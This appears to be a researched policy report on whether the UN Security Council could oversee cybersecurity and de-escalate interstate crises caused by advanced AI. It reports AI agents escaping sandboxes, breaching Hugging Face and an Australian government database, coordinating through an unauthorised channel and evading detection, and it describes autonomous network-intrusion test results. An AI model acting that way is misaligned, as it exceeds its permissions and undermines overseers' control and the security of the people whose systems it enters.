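# Could the UN Security Council coordinate cybersecurity and de-escalation between states over advanced AI?

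## The Security Council, cyber operations between states, and what advanced AI changes

The United Nations Security Council is the 15-member UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. It can impose sanctions, send peacekeepers and, in exceptional cases, authorise the use of force, and its decisions can bind all 193 member states. Since 2016 its members have held meetings on cybersecurity and, more recently, on artificial intelligence. Some proposals would have the Council oversee the security of cyberspace and maintain a procedure for calming crises that advanced AI causes between states, with a new international AI agency supplying the facts. As of December 2026 the Council has debated AI repeatedly, but it has no known standing body or procedure for it.

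### Members, votes and texts

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members of the Council. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms, five each year. In 2026 the elected members are Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. According to UN Geneva's *Kyrgyzstan wins seat on UN Security Council for first time ever* (2026), Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago and Zimbabwe will replace Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia on 1 January 2027.

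A Security Council decision needs nine votes out of fifteen. On matters of substance, any of the five permanent members can veto it by voting "no". An abstention does not count as a "no", so a permanent member that dislikes a text can let it through without supporting it. *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019), a guide by the independent organisation Security Council Report, notes that a state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council decides on the dispute's peaceful settlement. This requirement does not apply to decisions on sanctions or force.

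Procedural questions also need nine votes, but the veto does not apply. Putting an item on the agenda is procedural, and so is inviting someone to brief the members. Nine members who want to discuss a cyber operation by a permanent member can therefore hold the meeting over its objection, although it can still veto any resolution that follows. Council meetings have gone ahead over permanent members' objections. Of the ten procedural votes between 2014 and 2018, seven were about an agenda item, including four on human rights in North Korea. It is less clear whether setting up a new Council body is procedural. The General Assembly recommended in 1949 that the Council treat it as such, but the Council never acted on the recommendation.

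The five permanent members have used their vetoes unevenly. By the end of March 2019, the Soviet Union and then Russia had cast 141 vetoes and the United States 85, while France and the United Kingdom had cast none since 1989. Since 2022, the General Assembly has had to meet whenever a permanent member casts a veto, where other states can criticise the veto but not overturn it.

Of the three kinds of Security Council text discussed here, a resolution is the strongest and the only one members vote on. Even a resolution binds states only in part. As a rule of thumb, states must comply with what the Council "decides", while what it "calls upon" them to do is a recommendation. A presidential statement is weaker than a resolution. It is a formal text that the Council's president issues on behalf of all the members, and it goes into the official record. A press statement is weaker still. The members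 agree on the wording and the president gives it to journalists, but it is not a formal act of the Council.

Both kinds of statement need the consent of all fifteen members, so Denmark or Panama can block a press statement even though neither can veto a resolution. A mild text is therefore not always easier to agree on, and members often reach agreement only by weakening its wording. They did agree on a presidential statement about scientific developments in October 2024. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) describes it as a sign that all five permanent members accept that the subject deserves more systematic attention in the Council.

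### Meetings that are not quite meetings

The Council has done much of its work on technology outside its formal sessions, most often in Arria-formula meetings, named after Diego Arria, the Venezuelan ambassador who started the practice in 1992. One or more Council members host the meeting and invite whomever they like, including academics, companies and campaigners. These are not legally Council meetings, attendance is optional, and they cannot produce decisions. Spain and Senegal hosted the first one on cybersecurity in late 2016. Security Council Report counts 23 meetings on technology since then, nearly two-thirds of them in this format, and attributes the preference for informal meetings partly to the sensitivity of the subject.

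An informal interactive dialogue is more private. Council members hold a closed meeting with a government or official they want to question directly. Peru called one in July 2019 on the dangers and uses of drones. According to Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods*, members now use these dialogues, or private formal meetings, more often than Arria-formula meetings to hear visiting delegations.

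"Any other business", the last item in the Council's closed consultations, is quicker than either. A member can use it to raise almost anything at short notice, without first getting agreement on the agenda. The talks leave no public record. For a government that has just discovered an intruder in its power grid, this may be the fastest way to raise the subject with all five permanent members at once, though the discussion does not commit anyone to anything.

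### Cyber operations and the problem of attribution

A cyber operation is an action through computer networks that spies on, disrupts or damages systems. UN texts generally use "ICTs" (information and communications technologies) instead of "cyber". Specialists classify the harm by what the operation undermines. Copying a ministry's email breaches confidentiality, altering a bank's records destroys their integrity, and shutting down a hospital's network removes its availability. Governments tend to treat spying alone as a grey area and reserve their strongest protests for damage and disruption. They also disagree about what the subject covers. Some prefer "information security", which includes hostile content such as propaganda, so two delegations that both call for a secure cyberspace may want different things.

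Attribution means establishing who carried out an operation and whether a state is legally responsible for it. Answering one of these questions does not always answer the other.

The technical question is which machine the operation came from and which group was using it. Attackers route their traffic through proxy servers and other people's computers, and sometimes plant clues that point to somebody else. The evidence may be in several countries, some of them unwilling to hand it over. Even a good investigation can trace an operation to a particular network without finding out who ordered it.

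Even after investigators identify the group behind a cyberattack, a state that wants to hold another state responsible must show a link between the group and that state. Security Council Report lists direct control, funding, operational support or, at a minimum, knowing tolerance of the activity on the state's territory. Some case law is stricter. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that funding and arming a rebel force did not by itself make the rebels' acts those of the United States. Tolerance is an even weaker basis for attribution, because a government that knowingly allows an attack may be responsible for its own failure to act without being responsible for the attack.

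Whether to accuse another state publicly is then a political choice. Governments often want very strong evidence first, partly because an accusation creates pressure to respond. A state may also know who attacked it but be unable to prove it without exposing its own spies. The facts of a cyber incident will therefore often be in dispute when Council members most need them.

### What AI changes

The best current evidence on what AI systems can do in cyber operations comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It builds simulated company networks, called "cyber ranges", and directs a model to break into them.

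In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, on The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack from first reconnaissance to full takeover of a network. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts, and that it averaged 22 steps. The network was small and weakly defended, and no one was trying to stop the intruder, so AISI declined to say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. By May a newer version of Mythos had cleared all of the institute's existing simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI had estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities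 were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months.

The institute then spent five months on a tougher range, Zero Energy. It represents a firm doing sensitive commercial research, with separate network areas for office work, administration and research, and many of the protections security experts recommend. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no planted way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research area without human help.

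AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the score as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI said that the models had devised and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges, and that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models' cyber capability as "Critical".

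The caveats are substantial, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, sets them out at length:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so members of the public using the released versions would not get the same help.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, was watching it or responding.
- One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the machines' security updates dated from before September 2026.
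- An error in the set-up let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the outer machines.
- The network was small, had no real users and did not rely on cloud services, as most companies now do.

Some of these made the task easier than a real attack would be. The set-up error is the most problematic because it removed a stage that AISI had meant to test. But AISI noted that a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. The two tests used different networks, so the scores of 3 in 10 and 10 in 10 aren't directly comparable. The increase probably understates the change, because the second network was much harder. Neither test shows that a model can get past alert defenders, let alone disable a country's power supply.

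Evidence from real attacks is less dramatic. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks carried out with AI help (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The agency stressed that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave the typical attacker no new ability. They provided speed, scale and persistence at a lower price, partly because of cheap open models. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without much changing their aims. AI also helps defenders. It can spot intrusions faster than human analysts, according to the Stimson Center, an American think tank, and software makers have been fixing flaws at record rates. Still, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned in early November of a "real prospect of an unprecedented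 rise" in incidents over the coming months (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

For relations between states, the low cost may matter more than the success rate. Investigators have often taken skill and patience as signs that a government was behind an operation. If an AI system can supply both for a few hundred dollars, those signs become weaker evidence and more actors become plausible suspects. No test has measured this effect, but it follows fairly directly from the prices. Speed adds another risk, because a state that lets software choose its response to an intrusion in order to keep up with the attacker may retaliate before any official has asked who the attacker was.

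### Three kinds of crisis

Three kinds of AI crisis between states matter for the Council, and a procedure that suits one may be useless for another.

In an **AI-assisted attack**, one state uses AI in a cyber operation against another. Early and limited forms already exist. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* describes malware aimed at Ukraine's security and defence sector, which the country's computer emergency team detected in July 2025. The malware used a language model to generate its commands once inside a system, and was linked to APT28, a Russian-backed hacking group. The article also describes Iranian, Chinese and North Korean groups using such models to write deceptive emails or scout targets. The danger in such a crisis is that the victim blames the wrong state, or responds to the right one more harshly than the operation deserved.

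In a **cross-border AI accident**, a private company's AI system causes harm in another country that no government ordered or wanted. The system might follow a careless instruction, or its operators might lose control of it, so that it acts against their intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that during the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. If one of the systems they reached had belonged to a foreign air force, the air force would have struggled to tell the accident from an attack. Both governments in such a case have an interest in stopping the AI system quickly, but the victim's government has to believe the other's account, and the company holds most of the evidence.

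In a **preventive crisis**, a state considers sabotage, a threat or an armed strike to stop a rival's AI project before anything has gone wrong. It fears that the project will give the rival a lasting military advantage or produce a system that nobody controls. The case for expecting such a crisis rests much more on argument than on recorded events. Martin mentions that China's top intelligence official has voiced concern about what AI will do to cybersecurity, but that is far from planning an attack. The dispute would be over what the project can do and what its owners intend, rather than over attribution, since everyone may know whose project it is. To settle it, a government would have to open some of its most secret work to inspection.

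## The case for a Security Council mechanism on AI and cybersecurity

Governments and researchers who want the Council to do more start from the UN Charter, which gives it "primary responsibility" for international peace and security. They argue that if a cyber operation can shut down a country's hospitals, it is the Council's business for the same reason an air raid would be. The Stimson Center's *Strengthening Global Cyber Resilience Through UN Security Council Initiatives* derives a role for the Council in digital security directly from this responsibility. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has made a similar point to Council members. In September 2025, he warned them that AI-enabled cyberattacks could destroy critical infrastructure in minutes, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). In November 2026,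 he told them they had "a special duty" to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising peace, as Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported.

Another argument for using the Council is that it can bind every UN member, including states that would never sign a treaty on AI, through decisions under Chapter VII of the Charter, the part on sanctions and force. The General Assembly can mostly only recommend, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. The Council can also meet at very short notice, because the Charter requires each Council member to keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times.

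Supporters regard the Security Council's membership as its greatest advantage. Its five permanent members are the states that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, and two of them, the United States and China, lead the world in AI. In a preventive crisis, the state with the alarming project and the state considering an attack on it would probably both be permanent members. Their ambassadors would already sit on the Council together, alongside those of thirteen other countries with strong reasons to want the dispute settled. The membership is also the plan's obvious weakness, because either state could veto a resolution against itself.

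Security Council Report argues that a single attack on a power grid may endanger civilians, help somebody evade sanctions, involve a terrorist group and put UN peacekeepers at risk. Existing Council bodies each look at one part of such an incident, and none has the technical expertise to assess the whole. The organisation also argues that the Council should prepare early, because some dangers may become fully visible only after a technology is in wide use, when they are harder to contain.

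This view has had broad support. At a Council debate in June 2024, South Korea delivered a joint statement for 63 states and the European Union, including France, the United Kingdom and, at that time, the United States. They called for a "comprehensive, responsive, and evidence-based approach" to cyber threats and said the Council should reinforce the General Assembly's work. Germany suggested the Council could put conflicts in cyberspace on its agenda, investigate them and help the parties settle them. It cited Article 34 of the Charter, which lets the Council investigate any situation that might lead to international friction.

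### The meeting of 23 September 2026

The argument was made most prominently in September 2026, when France held the Council's presidency and convened a ministerial-level briefing on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. France's foreign minister chaired it. A briefing is a formal meeting of the Council, unlike an Arria-formula meeting, but it doesn't commit members to anything. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France justified the briefing on the grounds that AI spreads expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry that people can use for harm as well as good.

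Security incidents had given the meeting some urgency. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sealed environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

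The Australian case resembles the cross-border AI accident described earlier, because an American company's system was inside a foreign government's computers. Australia is a US ally, and its prime minister spoke about the incident at a press conference. A government on bad terms with Washington might have been slower to believe it was an accident.

Four people from outside government briefed the Council. Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, told the ambassadors that AI agents from leading companies had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. Stanciuc quotes him rejecting the companies' argument that competition prevents them from slowing down: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for a common definition of an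 AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also wanted governments to license frontier AI.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and how dangerous they are, and for quick, accurate incident reporting. He also proposed secure channels through which governments, technical experts and critical infrastructure operators could warn one another of newly found weaknesses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted states to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for ways to verify that states keep their commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a notification system for AI incidents that matter to global security.

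Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, spoke as a recent victim. He suggested requiring companies to share the full record of what their agents did in an incident, so that others could learn from it. He was the most sceptical of the four about frightening language, and argued that science-fiction imagery should not drive decisions about AI. He thought the greater danger was an imbalance of power between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else.

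Despite their differences, all four wanted better information about AI incidents to reach people outside the company concerned. A government that finds a foreign AI system in its network needs such information to decide whether to treat it as an attack. But Xinhua's account does not mention any of them asking the Council to run the reporting system, which a technical agency or a network of national regulators could also do. The briefing therefore made a good case for incident reporting but a much less direct one for having the Council run it. Among the Council's members, the United States and China took opposite positions on international governance of AI.

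### Five designs, from weakest to strongest

Proposals for what the Council should set up range from a discussion group to a permanent committee with staff. The entries below for the third and fourth designs are partly extrapolation, because Morocco and Singapore each made only a brief suggestion to the Council in September 2025.

| Design | Who would take part | What would trigger it | What it would produce |
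|---|---|---|---|
| Informal expert group | Experts from Council members that choose to attend, with UN staff and outside specialists | A mandate due for renewal, or a serious incident | An informal summary by the chair |
| Regular briefings and reports | All fifteen members and the Secretary-General | The calendar | An assessment of threats, perhaps with recommendations |
| Resolution on AI and non-state actors | A committee of all fifteen members | A vote, followed by a lasting duty on every state | National laws and reports to the committee |
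| Coordination of responses | The Council itself | A conflict that AI has intensified | Requests to the parties, an investigation or sanctions |
| Standing mandate beside an AI agency | A Council committee with staff, and the agency | An alert from a state, the Secretary-General or the agency | Warnings, steps to calm the crisis and, if the votes are there, binding orders |

In March 2026, Security Council Report recommended an informal expert group on technology, peace and security. Its main attraction is that one or two Council members can start it if the others broadly support them, without a resolution or a statement that all fifteen accept. The United Kingdom started a group on the protection of civilians this way in 2009, and Germany and other members did the same for climate in 2020.

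The 2009 group meets mainly before the Council renews the mandate of a UN mission. The UN's humanitarian office and other agencies brief the members' experts, who discuss the main dangers to civilians and what the Council might do about them. The experts don't negotiate a text at these meetings, but the information helps them when they draft the resolution. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs could organise a similar group on technology, with company engineers among the guests. It could also meet after a major cyber incident, or to discuss emerging subjects that the Council has barely touched, such as quantum computing. A permanent member that disliked the group could stay away, but could not veto it.

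This is the only one of the five designs that now exists. Global Issues reports that an informal expert group with this name first met on 18 November 2026, but its notice includes no chair or mandate. If the group follows the recommended model, it brings together members' experts but is not an organ of the Council and can't make decisions.

Security Council Report proposes other modest measures alongside the group. Several members could promise to raise technology whenever they hold the monthly presidency, as Ireland, Kenya and Mexico did for women, peace and security in 2021. More than 20 current and former members have endorsed the 2021 promise, though they have kept it unevenly. UN staff could compile the language on technology that the Council has already agreed, which would save diplomats from negotiating it again, and could ask to brief members privately when a cyber incident hits a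 UN mission. Governments outside the Council could revive a dormant "group of friends" on cybersecurity, hold workshops, and have the General Assembly ask the Secretary-General how the Assembly and the Council should cooperate. Campaigners, researchers and companies would share analysis through a working group.

Its advice about meetings is more useful for an actual crisis. Council members could invite senior officials from both states to an informal interactive dialogue, which would spare both a public accusation. They could also raise the matter under "any other business", as Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States did in March 2020 with a cyberattack on Georgia, although that attack had happened about five months earlier.

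Formal meetings can help too. In September 2024, after thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon, the Lebanese government accused Israel of a "large-scale cyberattack" and Algeria requested a briefing. Russia, which generally wants cyber issues kept out of the Council, used the meeting to urge Lebanon to try the Points of Contact Directory, a UN list of officials whom states can reach about a serious cyber incident. The Council thus publicized a tool created through the General Assembly's process, though it is unclear whether the directory helped Lebanon.

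**Briefings and reports.** Several states want the Secretary-General to report to the Council regularly. South Korea proposed regular reports on how cyber threats affect the Council's work, the United Arab Emirates proposed an annual report on threats worldwide, and Slovenia asked for regular briefings on AI. These would give all the members the same public assessment at the same time, whether or not they had wanted one, which is an advantage over an expert group. But the Secretary-General has no intelligence service, so the quality of the reports would depend on what governments and companies chose to disclose.

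Even this is hard to agree on. Earlier drafts of the October 2024 presidential statement apparently encouraged the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in reports on conflicts already before the Council, and also mentioned expert advice and partnerships with scientists. The members removed all of this before adopting the statement.

**A resolution on non-state actors.** Morocco suggested that the Council consider an approach like resolution 1540 for AI in the hands of terrorists and other non-state actors. That resolution, adopted in 2004, requires every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors, and a Council committee reviews how states carry it out. An AI version would be the first design here with legal force, though it is disputed how far the Council may legislate for the whole world.

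It would also have a political advantage, because the permanent members share an interest in keeping dangerous tools from terrorists. China has urged the Council to prioritize the misuse of AI by terrorist groups, extremists and criminal networks. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that the Council was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years in September 2026, after tense talks over naming specific groups and new wording about technology.

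The analogy with weapons is limited because a state can guard enriched uranium but can't take back an AI model once anyone can download it. The drafters would also have to decide how to treat AI companies, which are themselves non-state actors. Resolution 1540 exempts those acting under a state's lawful authority, so an AI version might push governments towards the licensing that Bengio wants. Licensing would help prevent some accidents, but it would do little about an attack that a government ordered.

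**Coordinated responses.** Singapore suggested that the Council could coordinate international responses to situations "turbo-charged and catalysed by AI". This is closer to crisis management than anything above it in the table. Presumably the Council would use its existing powers, such as investigating, calling on the parties to hold back and imposing sanctions, while coordinating other countries' responses. But armed forces already use AI to choose targets and hackers use it to write malware, so nearly every conflict may soon meet that description. The Council would need a narrower test, perhaps whether AI had made the conflict faster or the facts harder to establish.

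**A standing mandate beside an AI agency.** In the strongest design, the Council would permanently oversee the security of cyberspace and keep a procedure ready for crises over advanced AI, while a new AI agency would supply the facts. This design combines separate proposals, and no single published text is known to propose all of it.

The idea for the agency comes largely from the Stimson Center and its partners, who called for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in a 2023 report on international cooperation. The Jordan Times' *A breakthrough opportunity for global governance* describes the agency as a source of expert advice, including on cyber matters, and an Inter Press Service article says it would advise both the General Assembly and the Council. Neither article describes a Council mandate over cyberspace. The idea of regular threat reports comes from South Korea and the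 United Arab Emirates, and the crisis procedure draws on Germany's idea of investigating and settling conflicts in cyberspace.

Stimson's more recent work has not combined these elements either. The headline recommendations on peace and security in *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (Ponzio, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) include a more representative Council, possible limits on the veto and early warning of conflicts caused by climate change, but not a Council mandate for AI or cyberspace. The report's flagship proposals place AI with the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both of which the General Assembly set up.

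The combination would still have an advantage over the weaker designs. After a cross-border accident, the Council could press both governments to wait until an agency with access to the company's records could tell them what the AI system had been doing. In a preventive crisis, the agency might inspect the project that one side fears. All of this assumes that the states concerned would let inspectors in, which is doubtful for the most secret projects.

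### What "overseeing secure cyberspace" could mean

The existing proposals point to four jobs for the Council that are narrower than policing the internet, which is what "coordinating cybersecurity" sounds like. The Council has neither the staff nor the consent to police the internet, and private companies own much of the infrastructure.

Threat reporting is the simplest task for such a mechanism. A small staff could collect what governments, companies and testing institutes have disclosed, and tell Council members which dangers are growing. For example, it could have told them about the UK AI Security Institute's results on company networks without waiting for a member to raise them.

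The Council could also name protected targets. The General Assembly has endorsed eleven voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace, and UN members have discussed restraint towards critical infrastructure for years. The Council could declare that attacks on hospitals, power grids or nuclear command systems endanger international peace, and repeat those norms in its decisions about particular countries. Slovenia has suggested that the Council consider adding cybercriminals to sanctions lists. A list of protected targets backed by sanctions would carry more weight than another appeal for responsible behaviour. However, sanctions would require someone to establish who was responsible for an attack, and a permanent member could veto sanctions against itself or its allies.

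Sharing warnings of vulnerabilities would do more immediate good but raise a harder problem. Altman's secure channels could let an operator in one country fix a flaw that a company in another had discovered. But intelligence services use unrepaired flaws to break into their rivals' systems. If all fifteen Council members received a warning, several would have strong reasons to exploit the flaw before others had installed the fix. A workable system would probably send the details to the software's maker first and tell the Council only that a serious danger existed.

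Finally, a Council mechanism could help states under attack. Many governments can't investigate a sophisticated intrusion or prove who was behind it. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes how often developing countries in the September 2025 debate spoke of being left behind, and raises the question of how the Council can help states and UN missions build the cybersecurity they need to use AI safely. Security Council Report mentions a more ambitious possibility, that UN peace operations could help a country secure its networks and identify attackers, and might even disrupt those attackers. For a small state, help of this kind may be the most valuable part of the mechanism. But disrupting an attacker would be very different from lending a state an investigator, especially if the attacker worked for a permanent member.

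### Five gaps and the case for using what exists

In September 2026 researchers at New York University examined why the Council does so little about AI after debating it so often. The Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* identifies five practical gaps:

- The Council has no organised access to technical expertise on the risks of AI.
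- It does not consistently consider AI when it deals with particular countries.
- Its existing bodies struggle to establish who is responsible when AI is involved.
- It has not worked out when AI creates a "threat to the peace" under Article 39 of the Charter, the finding that opens the way to sanctions and force.
- It lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation and the monitoring of sanctions.

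The researchers nevertheless advise against a new subsidiary body or agenda item, because either would need more agreement among the permanent members than now exists. They prefer to adapt existing tools. The Council could schedule recurring briefings on AI, include AI risks in its analysis of each country, and have its expert panels look for violations that involve AI. It could also clarify how Article 39 applies. They think the Council mostly lacks the political will to use its existing tools differently.

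This is sound advice for a Council that agrees on so little, and the new expert group fits it well. The group can help with the first two gaps by providing technical expertise and bringing AI into discussions of particular countries. It can do much less about responsibility, because better briefings don't enable the Council's members to compel a company to hand over its logs, which may be the evidence everyone needs after an AI-assisted attack. The adaptations would therefore do more to inform the Council before a crisis than to help it investigate during one.

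The researchers expect the permanent members to resist limits on the military AI they are developing. They think it would be less contentious to start with the Council's own use of AI to prevent conflict and run peace operations, the subject of an informal interactive dialogue on 2 September 2026. That may build some habit of cooperation, but using AI to monitor a ceasefire is very different from restraining a rival's AI project.

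Supporters also argue that the debates themselves have value. When states repeatedly endorse a principle such as "meaningful human control" over weapons, they contribute to customary international law, which grows out of what states do and what they believe the law requires. This process is slow, and endorsing a principle is easier than acting on it. In November 2026, a few days before the Council debated AI and drones again, around 100 countries failed to win agreement in Geneva to negotiate a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons.

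## The case for leaving the subject to the General Assembly

Many governments accept that a cyber operation can endanger peace but don't want the Security Council in charge of cybersecurity. They would leave it to the General Assembly, which has worked on the subject since 1998 and now has a permanent body for it.

Supporters of the General Assembly argue first that most states would have no vote on rules made by the Council. Standards for how states behave in cyberspace are meant for all 193 UN members, but in any year 178 of them have no seat on the Council. Tonga and Kiribati, for example, have a great deal at stake but would have no vote if the Council wrote rules on hospitals and submarine cables. In the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript of a meeting that July, Tonga's delegate describes how ransomware encrypted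 the country's health records in 2025 and forced its hospitals to return to pen and paper. Kiribati's capital got its first submarine cable the same year, and Kiribati's delegate called the protection of such links "existential".

The same governments argue that a second forum would split the work. Few diplomats know the subject well, and a small mission may have one person covering it along with many other issues. The agreed wording took years to negotiate, and a different Council text would let a state quote whichever version suited it.

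They also expect Council meetings on cyber incidents to worsen relations between governments. Members would be discussing attacks before anyone could prove who was responsible, so one government would accuse another and the other would deny it.

### What five governments object to

Russia objects most strongly to Council involvement. At the Council's cyber debate in June 2024, it argued that spreading the topic across UN bodies could nullify what the Assembly had achieved over decades, and it opposed regular Council meetings on the subject. It said such talks might become "another exchange of unsubstantiated allegations" until the problem of attribution is solved. According to Security Council Report, Russia also doubts that AI as a general theme falls within the Council's mandate. The Stimson Center reports that in September 2025 Russia told the Council that Council work on AI would duplicate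 the work of the Assembly's new cyber body and of an expert group on autonomous weapons.

The point about attribution is sound, but Russia also has an interest in making it, because its veto can't stop the Council from holding a public meeting about Russia's hackers. Russia doesn't avoid the Council altogether, either. In July 2026 its delegate cited an informal Council meeting on low-orbit satellites to support Russia's complaints about them.

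China's objection is mostly about expertise. When the Council met in November 2024 on ransomware attacks against hospitals, China called the issue "highly specialized and technical" and suggested that other forums could discuss it in more depth. China does not rule out a role for the Council, since it has asked the Council to deal with terrorists' use of AI. In July 2026, its delegate noted that China's foreign minister had recently chaired a high-level Council meeting and called for solutions to the governance of cyberspace. China is stricter about requiring consensus, which in the Assembly's cyber process lets China, like every other state, block a text much as a veto would.

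Egypt said in June 2024 that the Council should not act as "a legislative body" setting norms for member states on matters that need an inclusive process. This objection would apply to a resolution on AI and non-state actors modelled on resolution 1540, but not to a Council meeting about one attack.

Brazil worries about scarce resources and divided negotiations. It told an informal Council meeting in May 2023 that another forum could work against "a single, global track" on cyber norms and make consensus harder. But it accepted that the Council may have to respond to specific incidents with tangible effects on peace and security. It has similarly asked the Council to stay ready for AI incidents, while warning against treating all of AI as a security problem.

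Switzerland made the narrowest objection, telling the June 2024 debate that developing rules of behaviour is the prerogative of the Assembly and its expert processes. Security Council Report cites this as an example of the view that the Council may promote agreed norms through its own tools but should not write new ones. Switzerland was also among the members that pressed the Council in 2024 to consider scientific developments more systematically, which led to a presidential statement that October.

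A procedure for calming one crisis would therefore avoid most of what Brazil, Egypt and Switzerland dislike, as long as the Council wrote no general rules. Russia would probably resist the procedure once the Council used it regularly.

### What the Assembly has built since 1998

The process began in 1998 with a Russian resolution that asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on information security. In 2004 the Assembly turned to a Group of Governmental Experts, fifteen specialists from different regions, and six such groups worked between then and 2021. The group that met in 2016 and 2017 could not agree on a report. In 2018 the United States and Russia each proposed a resolution, and the Assembly adopted both.

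From 2019 to 2021, the General Assembly ran two bodies with broadly similar mandates, a sixth expert group and a working group open to every member state. The Assembly was therefore already duplicating its own work, which is what its defenders warn a Council role would do. A second working group, chaired by Singapore, then continued alone until July 2025. Its final report mentions the need to keep AI systems and their training data safe and secure, according to the research institute IISD (2025).

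These groups produced several things that a Council mechanism would need. States agreed that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to what they do in cyberspace. They set up the Points of Contact Directory, for which 121 states had named officials by January 2026. They also agreed on the eleven norms, which appeared in the expert group's report of 2015. Four of these matter most when somebody attacks a hospital or a power grid:

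- A state should not conduct or knowingly support a cyber operation that breaks international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure.
- It should take appropriate measures to protect its own critical infrastructure.
- It should not knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful acts.
- It should respond when another state asks for help because malicious acts are affecting its critical infrastructure.

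The norms fit an AI-assisted attack well because they apply whether a person or a model wrote the malware. They fit a cross-border AI accident much less well because the first norm requires intent and the last requires malice, and there may be neither when an AI agent strays into a foreign hospital's network during a company's test. A helpful government would respond anyway, but a reluctant one could argue that the norm did not apply.

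### The Global Mechanism's first year

The Global Mechanism replaced the working group in 2026. It covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for states with weak defences. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) describes it as the first permanent forum for cyber diplomacy after two decades of temporary formats, and finds expectations of it sharply divided. According to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*, it will hold a plenary every year, meetings of two thematic groups, and a review conference every five years, the first in 2030.

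The UN's Global Mechanism started slowly. Its organisational session in March 2026 ended without agreement on an agenda or on who would lead the thematic groups, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. States adopted the agenda only at the first substantive plenary, held in New York from 20 to 24 July under Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador. By then López had chosen Australia and Egypt to lead the group on emerging threats and critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead the one on building states' capacities. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that some states, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, still wanted all members to elect or approve the leaders. The groups were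 due to meet for the first time in December.

Speakers in July largely agreed that, in cyber operations, AI finds weaknesses faster, makes deception more convincing and lets less skilled people attack. They disagreed about what the Global Mechanism should do in response. Estonia said on the opening day, according to the United Nations transcript, that the body should study AI's effect on cyber threats but is not a place to negotiate rules on AI governance. New Zealand took much the same view the next day.

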